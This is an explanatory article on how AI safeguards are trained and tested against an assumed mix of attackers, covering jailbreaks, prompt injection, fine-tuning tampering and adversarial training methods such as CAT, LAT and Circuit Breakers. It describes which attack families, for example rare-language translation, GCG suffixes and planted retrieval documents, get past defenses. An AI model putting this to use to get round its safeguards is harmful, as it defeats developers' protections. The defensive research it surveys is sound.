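# Assumed attacker distributions in AI safety defenses

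## What it means for a defense to assume a distribution of attackers

An assumed attacker distribution is the set of attackers, and the relative weight of each, that developers trained or tested an AI safeguard against, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Every safeguard against misuse has one, because nobody can train a model on all the ways people might abuse it. Developers instead work from samples, such as a collection of known attacks, a program that generates new ones, or a team paid to attack the model. A low rate of successful attacks therefore depends on both the safeguard and the sample. It applies after release only to the extent that real attackers resemble the sample, and they often have reasons to act differently.

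### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies to prompts. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep such a system from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when developers train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others surround the model, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes developers using several layers of safeguards, but finds that these cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behavior.

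A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user may rephrase the request, translate it into a language rare in the training data, or break it into innocent-looking parts. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. Injection is possible because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST.

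In a tampering attack, the attacker changes the model's weights or internal activations to remove a safeguard, most often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Fine-tuning also has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to legal drafting. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, cannot prevent harmful fine-tuning or recall the copies. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private, so an attacker may not need to download a model to tamper with it.

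To defend models against attacks, developers rely heavily on adversarial training, in which they collect or construct attacks and train the model to resist them. The corresponding form of testing is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems deliberately search for weaknesses. Both methods depend on examples, and developers need specific instances of a failure before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this need as the cause of a "cat and mouse" game in which attackers find a gap, developers close it, and attackers look for another.

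### Describing an attacker

A threat model specifies which attackers are in scope. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticized researchers defending image classifiers for mostly leaving their threat models vague. It asked them to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, and the order in which attacker and defender move. For language models, most of a threat model can be described by the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, method and budget.

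Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into four kinds: disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and getting past restrictions in order to misuse the model. An attacker's access may be limited to the prompt box, or it may include part of the training data, documents that the model will read, or the weights. Knowledge ranges from the white-box case, where the attacker knows the whole system including its weights, to the black-box case, where the attacker sees little beyond the model's replies. It also includes whether the attacker knows which defense is in place.

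The method is the attack family, a group of attacks that work by the same means, such as rephrasing a request or fine-tuning the weights. The budget covers attempts, computing power, skill and time, and leaving it out can make a result nearly meaningless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, says that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally promising, a single attempt would have worked less than 7% of the time. Ten attempts is also a tiny budget compared with that of some automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each for GCG, an automated method that searches for a short string to attach to a request. That is more than a quarter of a million queries for one string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

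Some papers explicitly specify their attacker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, assumes someone who can only send queries, does not know which defense is running, and uses prompts already in public circulation. The stated reason is that if a defense fails against off-the-shelf attacks, the failure cannot be attributed to an unusually strong attacker. That is sound, but a defense that withstands these attacks has still not been tested against stronger attackers. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defense, assumes an attacker who has enough computing power to optimize prompts on locally run models, but does not know the defense and cannot change the target's weights. It adds that attackers most commonly write a prompt by hand or copy one from an online forum. This is a claim about how often a certain kind of attacker appears, which a threat model usually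 does not address.

### The distribution assumed and the distribution that arrives

Let P stand for the assumed attacker distribution, θ for the model with its safeguards, and ℓ(θ, a) for the loss when attacker *a* goes to work on it. In the simplest case the loss is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The defender looks for the θ that minimizes

E[ℓ(θ, a)], with *a* drawn from P,

which is the average loss over the assumed attackers. Once the model is in use, the harm depends on

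E[ℓ(θ, a)], with *a* drawn from Q,

where Q is the distribution of attackers who actually arrive. Few defense papers print the first formula in terms of attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do so for their method TAR, and they themselves report its "sensitivity" to the distributions of adversaries sampled in training.

P consists of the set of attackers who get any weight and the weights themselves, which are easy to confuse. *AISA* restricts the set when it rules out attackers who alter the target's parameters, while its remark about forum prompts concerns the weights. Two research groups can adopt identically worded threat models and still work with very different P if one fills its training data with role-play and the other with ciphers.

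If the developer has published a success rate for each attack family, a reader with a better idea of Q can correct wrong weights by recomputing the average. The reader can't do this for a family missing from the set, because it has no published success rate. Gilmer and colleagues give an example from image and video recognition, where much of the defense literature assumed that an attacker could change a picture only slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can make much larger changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will put up with them as long as they can follow the fight. A defense tuned to invisible changes leaves this attacker out of its assumed distribution.

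*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes a related gap at the level of prompts. Adversarial training usually minimizes the worst loss in a small neighborhood of each prompt in a finite harmful set, but the goal is a low worst-case loss over the whole distribution of language. Training can fall short because its inputs miss parts of the space that attackers can use (coverage error) or because it fails to find the worst attack near the inputs it did use (search error). According to the paper, standard methods address search error and neglect coverage error, so a model may refuse an optimized attack string but comply when someone changes the tense of the request.

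### Where the assumption enters

Defenders rarely choose P explicitly. It results from smaller decisions, starting with which attacks to train on. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) notes that defenders often assume a curated dataset of prompts already labeled safe or adversarial. The curator's selection determines which attacks P includes, and the number of examples of each determines its weight. If training averages over examples, a family of attacks with a thousand examples counts ten times as much as a family with a hundred.

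This choice can matter even when everything else stays the same. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on attacks that another model had discovered through trial and reward, with no jailbreak templates to copy, and an otherwise identical model on a fixed attack family. The first generalized better to five attack families held out from both training and tuning, with a mean harmfulness score 43.2% below that of the undefended model. That mean also assumes a P, because it weights the five families equally. On one of the two benchmarks, translation attacks were more successful after the training, with their score rising from 0.040 to 0.115 out of 1. The bypasses were still weak, but a deployment that faced mostly translation attacks would not have benefited from the average improvement.

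The distribution P also includes the settings of an attack. A safeguard may stop an attacker who fine-tunes a model for 50 steps but not one who uses the same method for 5,000. The number of retries allowed in an automated search can matter in the same way.

A defense's test suite also assumes a distribution of attackers. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers commonly evaluate defenses on fixed datasets of known jailbreaks and injections, which had worked on some earlier model when published. These are static attacks, created before the defense existed and replayed against it unchanged. The assumed distribution therefore includes only past attackers, none of whom had seen the defense.

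A less visible entry point is the measure of success. Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of target behaviors an attacker eventually obtains. Ten attempts at one target with a single success give 10% on the first reading and 100% on the second. The measure also fixes what the attacker is supposed to want. The original test of StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, asked whether an attacker could make the model produce one fixed phrase, and an attacker who wants a private file sent out is a different opponent. In jailbreak research, many tests count any reply that is not a refusal. The graded score that Markasserithodi and colleagues use is

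(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply is. A rambling reply that earns the lowest mark on both counts as a success for the attacker under the first measure and as zero under the second. Behind the first stands an attacker content with any answer, behind the second one who needs usable help.

Human testers also assume a distribution of attacks. A red team of English-speaking security engineers is very unlikely to try attacks in Zulu or Guarani, even though researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages underrepresented in their training data.

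### Three families of attack

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overall attack success rate can depend on the weight given to each attack family. Three families of attack are used against a developer's model: rephrased requests, which succeed 1% of the time, role-play, which succeeds 5% of the time, and translation into a rare language, which succeeds 90% of the time. The developer's test suite contains 70% rephrasing, 30% role-play and no translation. After release, half of the attacks use translation.

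| Attack family | Success rate | Weight in the test (P) | Contribution | Weight after release (Q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 1% | 70% | 0.7 points | 30% | 0.3 points |
| Role-play | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points | 20% | 1.0 point |
| Translation | 90% | 0% | 0 points | 50% | 45.0 points |
| Overall | | | **2.2%** | | **46.3%** |

The model is the same in both columns, and the developer measured correctly. The overall rates differ by 44.1 points because the test included no translation attacks, the one family with a high success rate. If translation had made up 5% of the suite, replacing some of the rephrasing attacks, the overall rate would still have been only 6.65%, but the breakdown by family would have shown translation's 90% success rate.

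An attacker who is free to choose uses translation and succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which family the defense handles worst can try each one once, in any order. If the attempts are independent, the probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 90.6%.

Real defenses show a similar spread. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) tested many attacks against many defenses on Vicuna-7b, a small open-weight model. Against Prompt Guard, a classifier that flags suspicious prompts, the success rates of ten of the attacks ranged from 1% to 69%. They averaged 26.8%, but the four attacks Prompt Guard handled best averaged only 2%. The choice of attacks can even change which of two defenses looks better. RA-LLM, a method that checks whether a model still accepts a request after random parts of it are removed, does worse than Prompt Guard on those same four attacks,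 with an average attack success rate of 9.5%, but better on all ten, with an average of 14.8%. Which average is the right one to use depends on which attackers are expected.

### Why this is not ordinary distribution shift

This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model meets data unlike the data it learned from. For instance, a program trained on X-rays from one hospital may misread those from another with different equipment. Collecting samples from the new hospital and retraining the program fixes the problem because the patients don't change in response to the retraining, and nobody chose that hospital to exploit the program's weaknesses.

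If Q does not change, having P close to Q is also useful, because for a loss between 0 and 1, the two expected losses differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight. Hu and colleagues prove a bound of this type to justify training on generated prompts whose distribution is close to the true one. In the three-family example, the distance is 0.5, so the two rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points, and they differ by 44.1. If every attacker moves to translation, the distance from the test weights becomes 1, and the bound no longer limits how much the rates can differ.

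Attackers change their methods partly in response to the defense, so Q depends on θ. People who fail 99 times in 100 with rephrasing have reason to try something else, and those who find the weak family may post it where others can copy it. Gilmer and colleagues explain this in terms of who moves first. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Once the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. A developer could therefore match P to Q perfectly on the day of release and be wrong a month later, because the training had worked against the attackers of that day. The dependence is strongest for adaptive attackers, who design or search for an attack on one particular defense.

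Q does not always collapse onto the weakest point. Many people who try to misuse a model have little skill or patience, and if *AISA* is right about forum prompts, a large share of them copy what they find. Vassilev and colleagues argue on similar grounds that testing before release is still useful, though no amount of it can guarantee safety, because closing off the known routes may make an attack harder than would-be attackers can manage or more work than they are willing to do. In the example, the success rate depends on how hard the third family is to find and use. Translation takes a minute, so anyone can reach the 90% success rate. If the weak family instead took a month of skilled work to find, most attackers would stop at the first two and the success rate would stay near 2.2%, at least until someone published the method.

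## Average-case, worst-case and limited-budget claims of robustness

Suppose the developer in the three-family example publishes the 2.2% success rate. One reader may conclude that the model is safe against typical attackers, another that it is safe against every kind of attack on the developer's list, and a third that breaking it takes more resources than most people will spend. The test supports only the first conclusion, and only if typical attackers use attacks like those in the test.

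### Three claims behind one success rate

Let ℓ(θ, a) now be the probability that attacker *a* succeeds against model θ. An average-case claim concerns the mean over the assumed distribution:

E[ℓ(θ, a)] ≤ ε, with *a* drawn from P.

A worst-case claim names a set S of attackers and covers every one of them, however rare:

max ℓ(θ, a) ≤ ε, over all *a* in S.

A limited-budget claim assigns each attack a cost c(a), which may be money, time, queries or skill, and covers everything an attacker can do for an amount B:

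max ℓ(θ, a) ≤ ε, over all *a* with c(a) ≤ B.

A worst-case result over S gives the same bound for every distribution on S, so it implies the average-case claim. An average-case result implies much less about the worst case. If the average success rate is ε, an attack family with weight *w* can succeed at most ε/*w* of the time. The 2.2% average therefore limits role-play, which made up 30% of the test, to about 7.3%. A family with a weight of 1% could succeed every time and add only one percentage point to the average, and the average sets no limit on a family with no weight.

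A defense can pass an average-case test and still be very likely to fail against a persistent attacker. If a developer draws 300 attacks independently from P and none succeeds, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the average success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) distinguishes an average-case safety problem from a worst-case security problem. The safety problem is whether an ordinary user who fine-tunes a model will accidentally remove its safeguards, while the security problem is whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. Qi, Wei and colleagues consider progress on the safety problem worthwhile as long as nobody presents it as progress on the security problem.

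They also give an example of a well-stated limited claim, the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities command, lists these tools as hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and devices that apply pressure. The rating also specifies where the expert attacks, which is the door and front face according to ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005). A later UL bulletin (2009) lists separate classes for attacks on the door and body (TL-15X6) and for attacks with torches and explosives. A buyer can check whether these limits suit the room where the safe will stand.

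A fifteen-minute limit is useful for burglars because they may be interrupted. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can work on them undisturbed for months, so a limit on time or computation has to be justified by the resources attackers have. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object to threat models that cap an attacker at, say, a few thousand steps of computation. They argue that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, the slower one is no more robust. The objection applies to caps that are low relative to attackers' resources. A defense that raised the cost of an attack from ten dollars to ten million would be useful, even though the attack would still be possible.

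Budgets can also be miscalculated. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defense for systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have planted. They first derived that two of the layers would hold as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. The limits they then measured on three document collections were about 21%, 25% and 56%. With one planted document among five, well within the derived limit, 13% of attacks succeeded.

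### The min-max objective

Much of adversarial training goes back to an objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, D the distribution of ordinary images, δ the change an attacker makes, S now the set of permitted changes, and L the training loss. The attacker finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the developer chooses the weights that minimize the average loss after those changes. The objective is therefore worst-case over changes and average-case over images. If its value is close to zero, almost no image drawn from D can be changed within S to fool the classifier, though changes outside S might still fool it.

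Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted change, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into S if needed. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no attacker who relies only on gradients would do much better.

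On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 93.2% against a single 40-step run of PGD and to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Even here, then, the measured robustness depended on the attacker's budget. On CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by much less.

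Mądry and colleagues compared their gradient-limited attacker to the attackers in cryptography, who are assumed to have bounded computing power. The comparison is loose because cryptographers usually base a security claim on a specific mathematical problem that has resisted solution for decades, whereas the conjecture about gradients rested on experiments with two image datasets.

### How far a result under P carries to Q

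An average-case result under P does carry over to another distribution Q if the two are close. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Then, for a fixed model,

| E[ℓ] under P − E[ℓ] under Q | ≤ 2M · TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The difference between the two averages is the sum of ℓ(θ, a) × (P(a) − Q(a)) over all attackers. No term can exceed M × |P(a) − Q(a)| in size, and those absolute differences add up to twice the total variation distance, so the difference is at most 2M times that distance, which is the bound Hu and colleagues prove. The distance is the smallest share of attackers one would have to replace to turn P into Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no attacker in common. A success rate runs from 0 to 1, so subtracting ½ from it makes M equal to ½, and the bound becomes the distance itself, as in the three-family example.

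The bound is informative when the distance is small. If a model fails 2% of the time under P and Q differs in 5% of the attackers, it fails at most 7% of the time under Q. If a share *q* of the attackers under Q use an attack family absent from P, the distance is at least *q*. No better argument can remove this gap, because the test results under P would be the same whether the model stopped every attack in the new family or none. If all attackers use the new family, the bound is 2M, the full width of the range from −M to M.

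When failures are rare, a different bound is often tighter than the one based on total variation distance. If no attack is more than *k* times as common under Q as under P, the success rate under Q is at most *k* times the rate under P. For example, if the rate under P is 1% and *k* = 3, the rate under Q is at most 3%, even though the total variation distance could be as high as two thirds. This bound also fails when Q includes an attack family that P left out, because no finite *k* then exists.

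Even when P covers every family, developers rarely know how far it is from Q. The distance is defined over individual attacks, and it is hard to estimate from samples because freely written prompts seldom repeat word for word. The distance is easy to compute if prompts are sorted into families, but the bound then holds only if attacks within each family succeed equally often under P and Q. If real attackers write better role-play prompts than those in the test suite, success rates can differ even when P and Q give each family the same weight.

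### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers in image classification encountered most of these limits between 2017 and 2020. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and they measured the size of the alteration in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a cap on it lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and it falls between the other two in how heavily it lets an attacker alter a few pixels.

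Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3. The network did at least as well against smaller changes as at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

It did not extend reliably to other types of change either. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks of the same design, each on one of three types of change, and tested every network on all three. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits that each network still classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each image.

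| Trained on | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| All three | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

The last row comes from a training method that considers a step of each type at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one. It loses more than a quarter of the ℓ∞ accuracy but greatly improves worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR10, the same method reached 47.0% worst-case accuracy, compared with 40.6% for a network trained on the average over the three types.

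*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that a network's average accuracy across attack types can be much higher than its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the type for each image. A CIFAR10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes was 71.0% accurate against them. Its average accuracy across ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts was 40.0%, but its accuracy was only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between the two types for each image. The paper also proves that some trade-offs are unavoidable in a simplified classification task, because the features that resist ℓ∞ changes are the ones that ℓ1 changes can overturn. No classifier for that task has an average error below one half across ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, and always giving the same answer achieves that same error rate.

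Defending against each type of change separately still left a network vulnerable to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR10 network on the worse of the two changes for each image. It scored 65.7% against an attacker who had to pick one type and 56.0% against an attacker who could combine a reduced amount of each.

Training against one type of attack can also make a model weaker against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types on classifiers that sort photographs into 100 categories. Training on large elastic distortions, which bend an image as if it were printed on rubber, improved accuracy against them but lowered it against every other type. Compared with training on ℓ∞ changes, training on ℓ2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against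 everything else.

Maini and colleagues found a smaller drop when they left ℓ2 attacks out of training and kept the other two types. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell by only 2%. The result is encouraging but narrow, because ℓ2 lies between the two types they kept and they tested it only with PGD.

Tests with PGD alone had already misled people. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network, trained on ℓ∞ changes, also resisted quite large ℓ2 changes. Maini and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture on the same type of change and found 68.8% accuracy against an ℓ2 version of PGD, but 18.2% against an attack that uses only the network's answers and ignores gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the discrepancy to first-layer filters that discard small pixel values. These left the loss flat in the directions that mattered around most images, so PGD had no useful gradient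 to follow and missed the network's existing weakness.

Many published defenses failed in this way within their own threat models. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially, with the last still classifying 55% of images correctly under attack. Later accounts tend to count all seven as circumvented, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) does.

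One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which blocks gradients. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had scored 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

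The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defenses with attacks designed for them. Nearly all did so by 2020, up from close to none in 2017 and a third in 2018, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defenses they studied, again within each defense's own threat model. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one.

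The 13 defenses are not a random sample of the field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to each illustrate a distinct idea. They counted a defense as "circumvented" if its accuracy fell well below the published figure, and did not aim to reduce it to zero. For most of the 13, accuracy still fell to the level of a model without the defense.

Adversarial training has held up better than other defenses. The two 2018 defenses whose claims survived were both forms of it, with 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described it as empirically robust, but added that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not transfer across threat models. The main alternative is certified defenses, which come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. For the most common kind,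 that size is typically so small that people would fail to notice some larger changes too.

Language-model researchers have since repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses in 2025. In 2026, Mohanty and colleagues reported that their own defense cut the success of a replayed attack from 79% to 1%. When the attacker changed only the formatting of the planted documents, 62% of attacks succeeded with the defense and 56% without it.

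### Theory for attacks nobody has listed

The min-max objective requires a set S that someone has written down. Learning theorists have asked what a defender can guarantee without one.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs. The learner receives labeled examples from a distribution P and a batch of unlabeled test inputs, some of which it may decline to classify. It fits a classifier to the labeled examples, then searches for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs. It declines to classify the inputs on which it finds such disagreement. An attacker gains little from strange inputs, because the classifiers are likely to disagree on them.

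With *n* examples of each kind, the error rate on test inputs and the share of inputs from P that the learner declines both shrink roughly as √(d/n), where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. But the learner may decline any number of harmless inputs that do not resemble those from P.

The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class labels everything correctly, that the learner sees the whole batch before answering, and that *d* is small compared with *n*. The option to decline suits language models, which already refuse requests, but the other conditions mostly don't hold for them. A chatbot has to reply before seeing the next day's prompts, and the developer of an open-weight model never sees users' prompts. For a network with billions of weights, *d* is far larger than any collection of labeled attacks,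 so the formula gives no useful number. The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct label, which fits a filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless better than it fits a model that writes free text.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) still limits the attacker to a set of permitted changes but hides that set from the learner. The learner can submit a classifier and an example to an attacker, which returns a successful attack if one exists. The paper's bounds on the number of examples and queries require no assumption about the hidden set. They depend on the VC dimension and on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when inputs arrive one at a time. The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for simple rules, such as "everything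 above a certain number is positive" on the real line.

This setting resembles red-teaming, in which developers submit a model, receive attacks and retrain. But the strongest version of the guarantee needs an attacker who finds a successful attack whenever one exists, and no red team or attack program for language models comes close to that. With a weaker attacker, the learner can become robust only to the attacks that attacker can find, so choosing the attacker still means assuming a distribution of attacks.

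Game theorists take another route, which is to fix a list of attacker types and let each type choose its attack after seeing the defense. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, gave an algorithm for such games, which a system for scheduling security at Los Angeles International Airport used. The defender chooses a strategy *x* to maximize

Σ p(t) · u(x, a(t, x)),

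where p(t) is the probability of meeting type *t*, a(t, x) is the attack that type *t* finds most rewarding against *x*, and *u* is the defender's payoff. The distribution over types stays fixed, but the distribution over attacks shifts with the defense, which is the dependence of Q on θ that the total variation bound leaves out.

Using the invented success rates from the three-family example, suppose 90% of attackers copy a rephrased request from a forum, which works 1% of the time, and 10% look for the best method, which is translation at 90%. Overall success is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or 9.9%. Blocking every rephrased request would lower it only to 9.0%, although 90% of attackers use that method. Reducing translation's success rate to 10% would lower overall success to 1.9%, because the attackers who look for the best method would then have at most a 10% chance.

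Such games assume that the defender knows the types of attacker, their probabilities, the attacks open to each and what each wants. Airport planners can list the targets because an airport has a fixed number of terminals and roads. The order of moves in these games suits language models, since developers release a model and attackers then study it. But developers cannot list every attack, because people keep inventing new ones, and an attacker who can use an unlisted method will do better than in the calculated equilibrium.

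## Training language models on known jailbreaks and injections

Developers train language models on the attacks they can collect or generate. Most methods keep the min-max objective from image classification, but its inner step, searching for the most damaging change to each input, is much harder with text. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount and check whether the loss rises, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length.

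R2D2, an early method, ran GCG, the automated search for a short string to attach to a request, throughout training and taught the model to refuse requests that carried the strings. This took more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with seven billion weights, according to *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name that needs less computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that researchers also began to train on attacks that nobody could type because finding strong jailbreak prompts takes so much computation.

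### How each method generates its attacks

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed attacking those numbers directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request in HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests. It shifts each token's embedding in ten small steps toward values that make a harmful reply more likely, and no shift may exceed 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. CAT then adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

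log p(h | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) − log p(u | v),

where *x* is the request, δ the shift, *h* the harmful reply, *r* a refusal, and *u* a good reply to an ordinary prompt *v*. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful, since without it training can produce a model that refuses everything. The refusal is the same short sentence every time.

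One such attack took less than a hundredth of the computation of an R2D2 attack, and the whole training run took 299 times less than R2D2's. But the shifted embeddings rarely correspond to real text. CAT therefore relies on the assumption that a model which refuses a request under every small shift will also refuse it when an attacker rewrites it in words.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack deeper into the network. They used latent adversarial training (LAT), which shifts a model's internal activations at four layers spread through the network, each within a fixed distance. They reasoned that deeper layers represent a prompt more abstractly, so training there might remove a harmful behavior more thoroughly. For training data, they had a small model write harmful requests modeled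 on an existing list, kept those of medium length, and took one from each cluster of similar requests. LAT thus assumes that a real attack produces internal activations close to those that one of these requests would produce.

Refusal training with shifts to both embeddings and activations made Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, more resistant to the attacks tested. One was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request after reading the target's refusals. Ordinary refusal training raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while training with the shifts lowered it to 3.3%. The rate for GCG combined with a long list of example answers fell from 16.5% to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the model.

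Circuit Breakers, a method from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, generates no attacks at all. It starts from a set of harmful texts, many of them replies without the requests that led to them. A frozen copy of the original model and the model in training both process each text, and the training loss is

max(0, cos(a, b)),

where *a* and *b* are the two models' internal representations of the text and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The loss reaches zero when the new representation no longer points the way the old one did. A second loss keeps the representations of ordinary conversations unchanged. When the trained model begins a harmful reply, its internal state no longer supports the continuation, and the reply breaks down.

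Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" because the representation behind a harmful reply does not depend on the prompt that produced it. They argue that a developer therefore has to cover only a well-defined set of outputs, not every possible input. The method still assumes that the harmful texts used in training include the kinds of harm attackers want, and that a reply produced under attack resembles those texts inside the model. The team also used known attacks, static ones from HarmBench, to choose the training settings. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for multilingual attacks fell from 19.3% to 3.5%. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later made a few changes to an existing attack on embeddings and succeeded every time.

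MixAT trains models on attacks that combine text changes with embedding shifts. It first rewrites a harmful request with PAP, a program that rephrases requests using persuasion techniques, and then shifts the embeddings of the result, so the shifts start from text an attacker might send. The method relies on the assumption that persuasive rewrites, with a small region around each, come close enough to other kinds of attack.

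The table shows results that *MixAT* reports for several training methods on Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. The last column counts a request if any of seven tests succeeded, including making the request directly.

| Training attacks | GCG | Persuasion (PAP) | PAIR | Any of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
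| GCG strings (R2D2) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Persuasion only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
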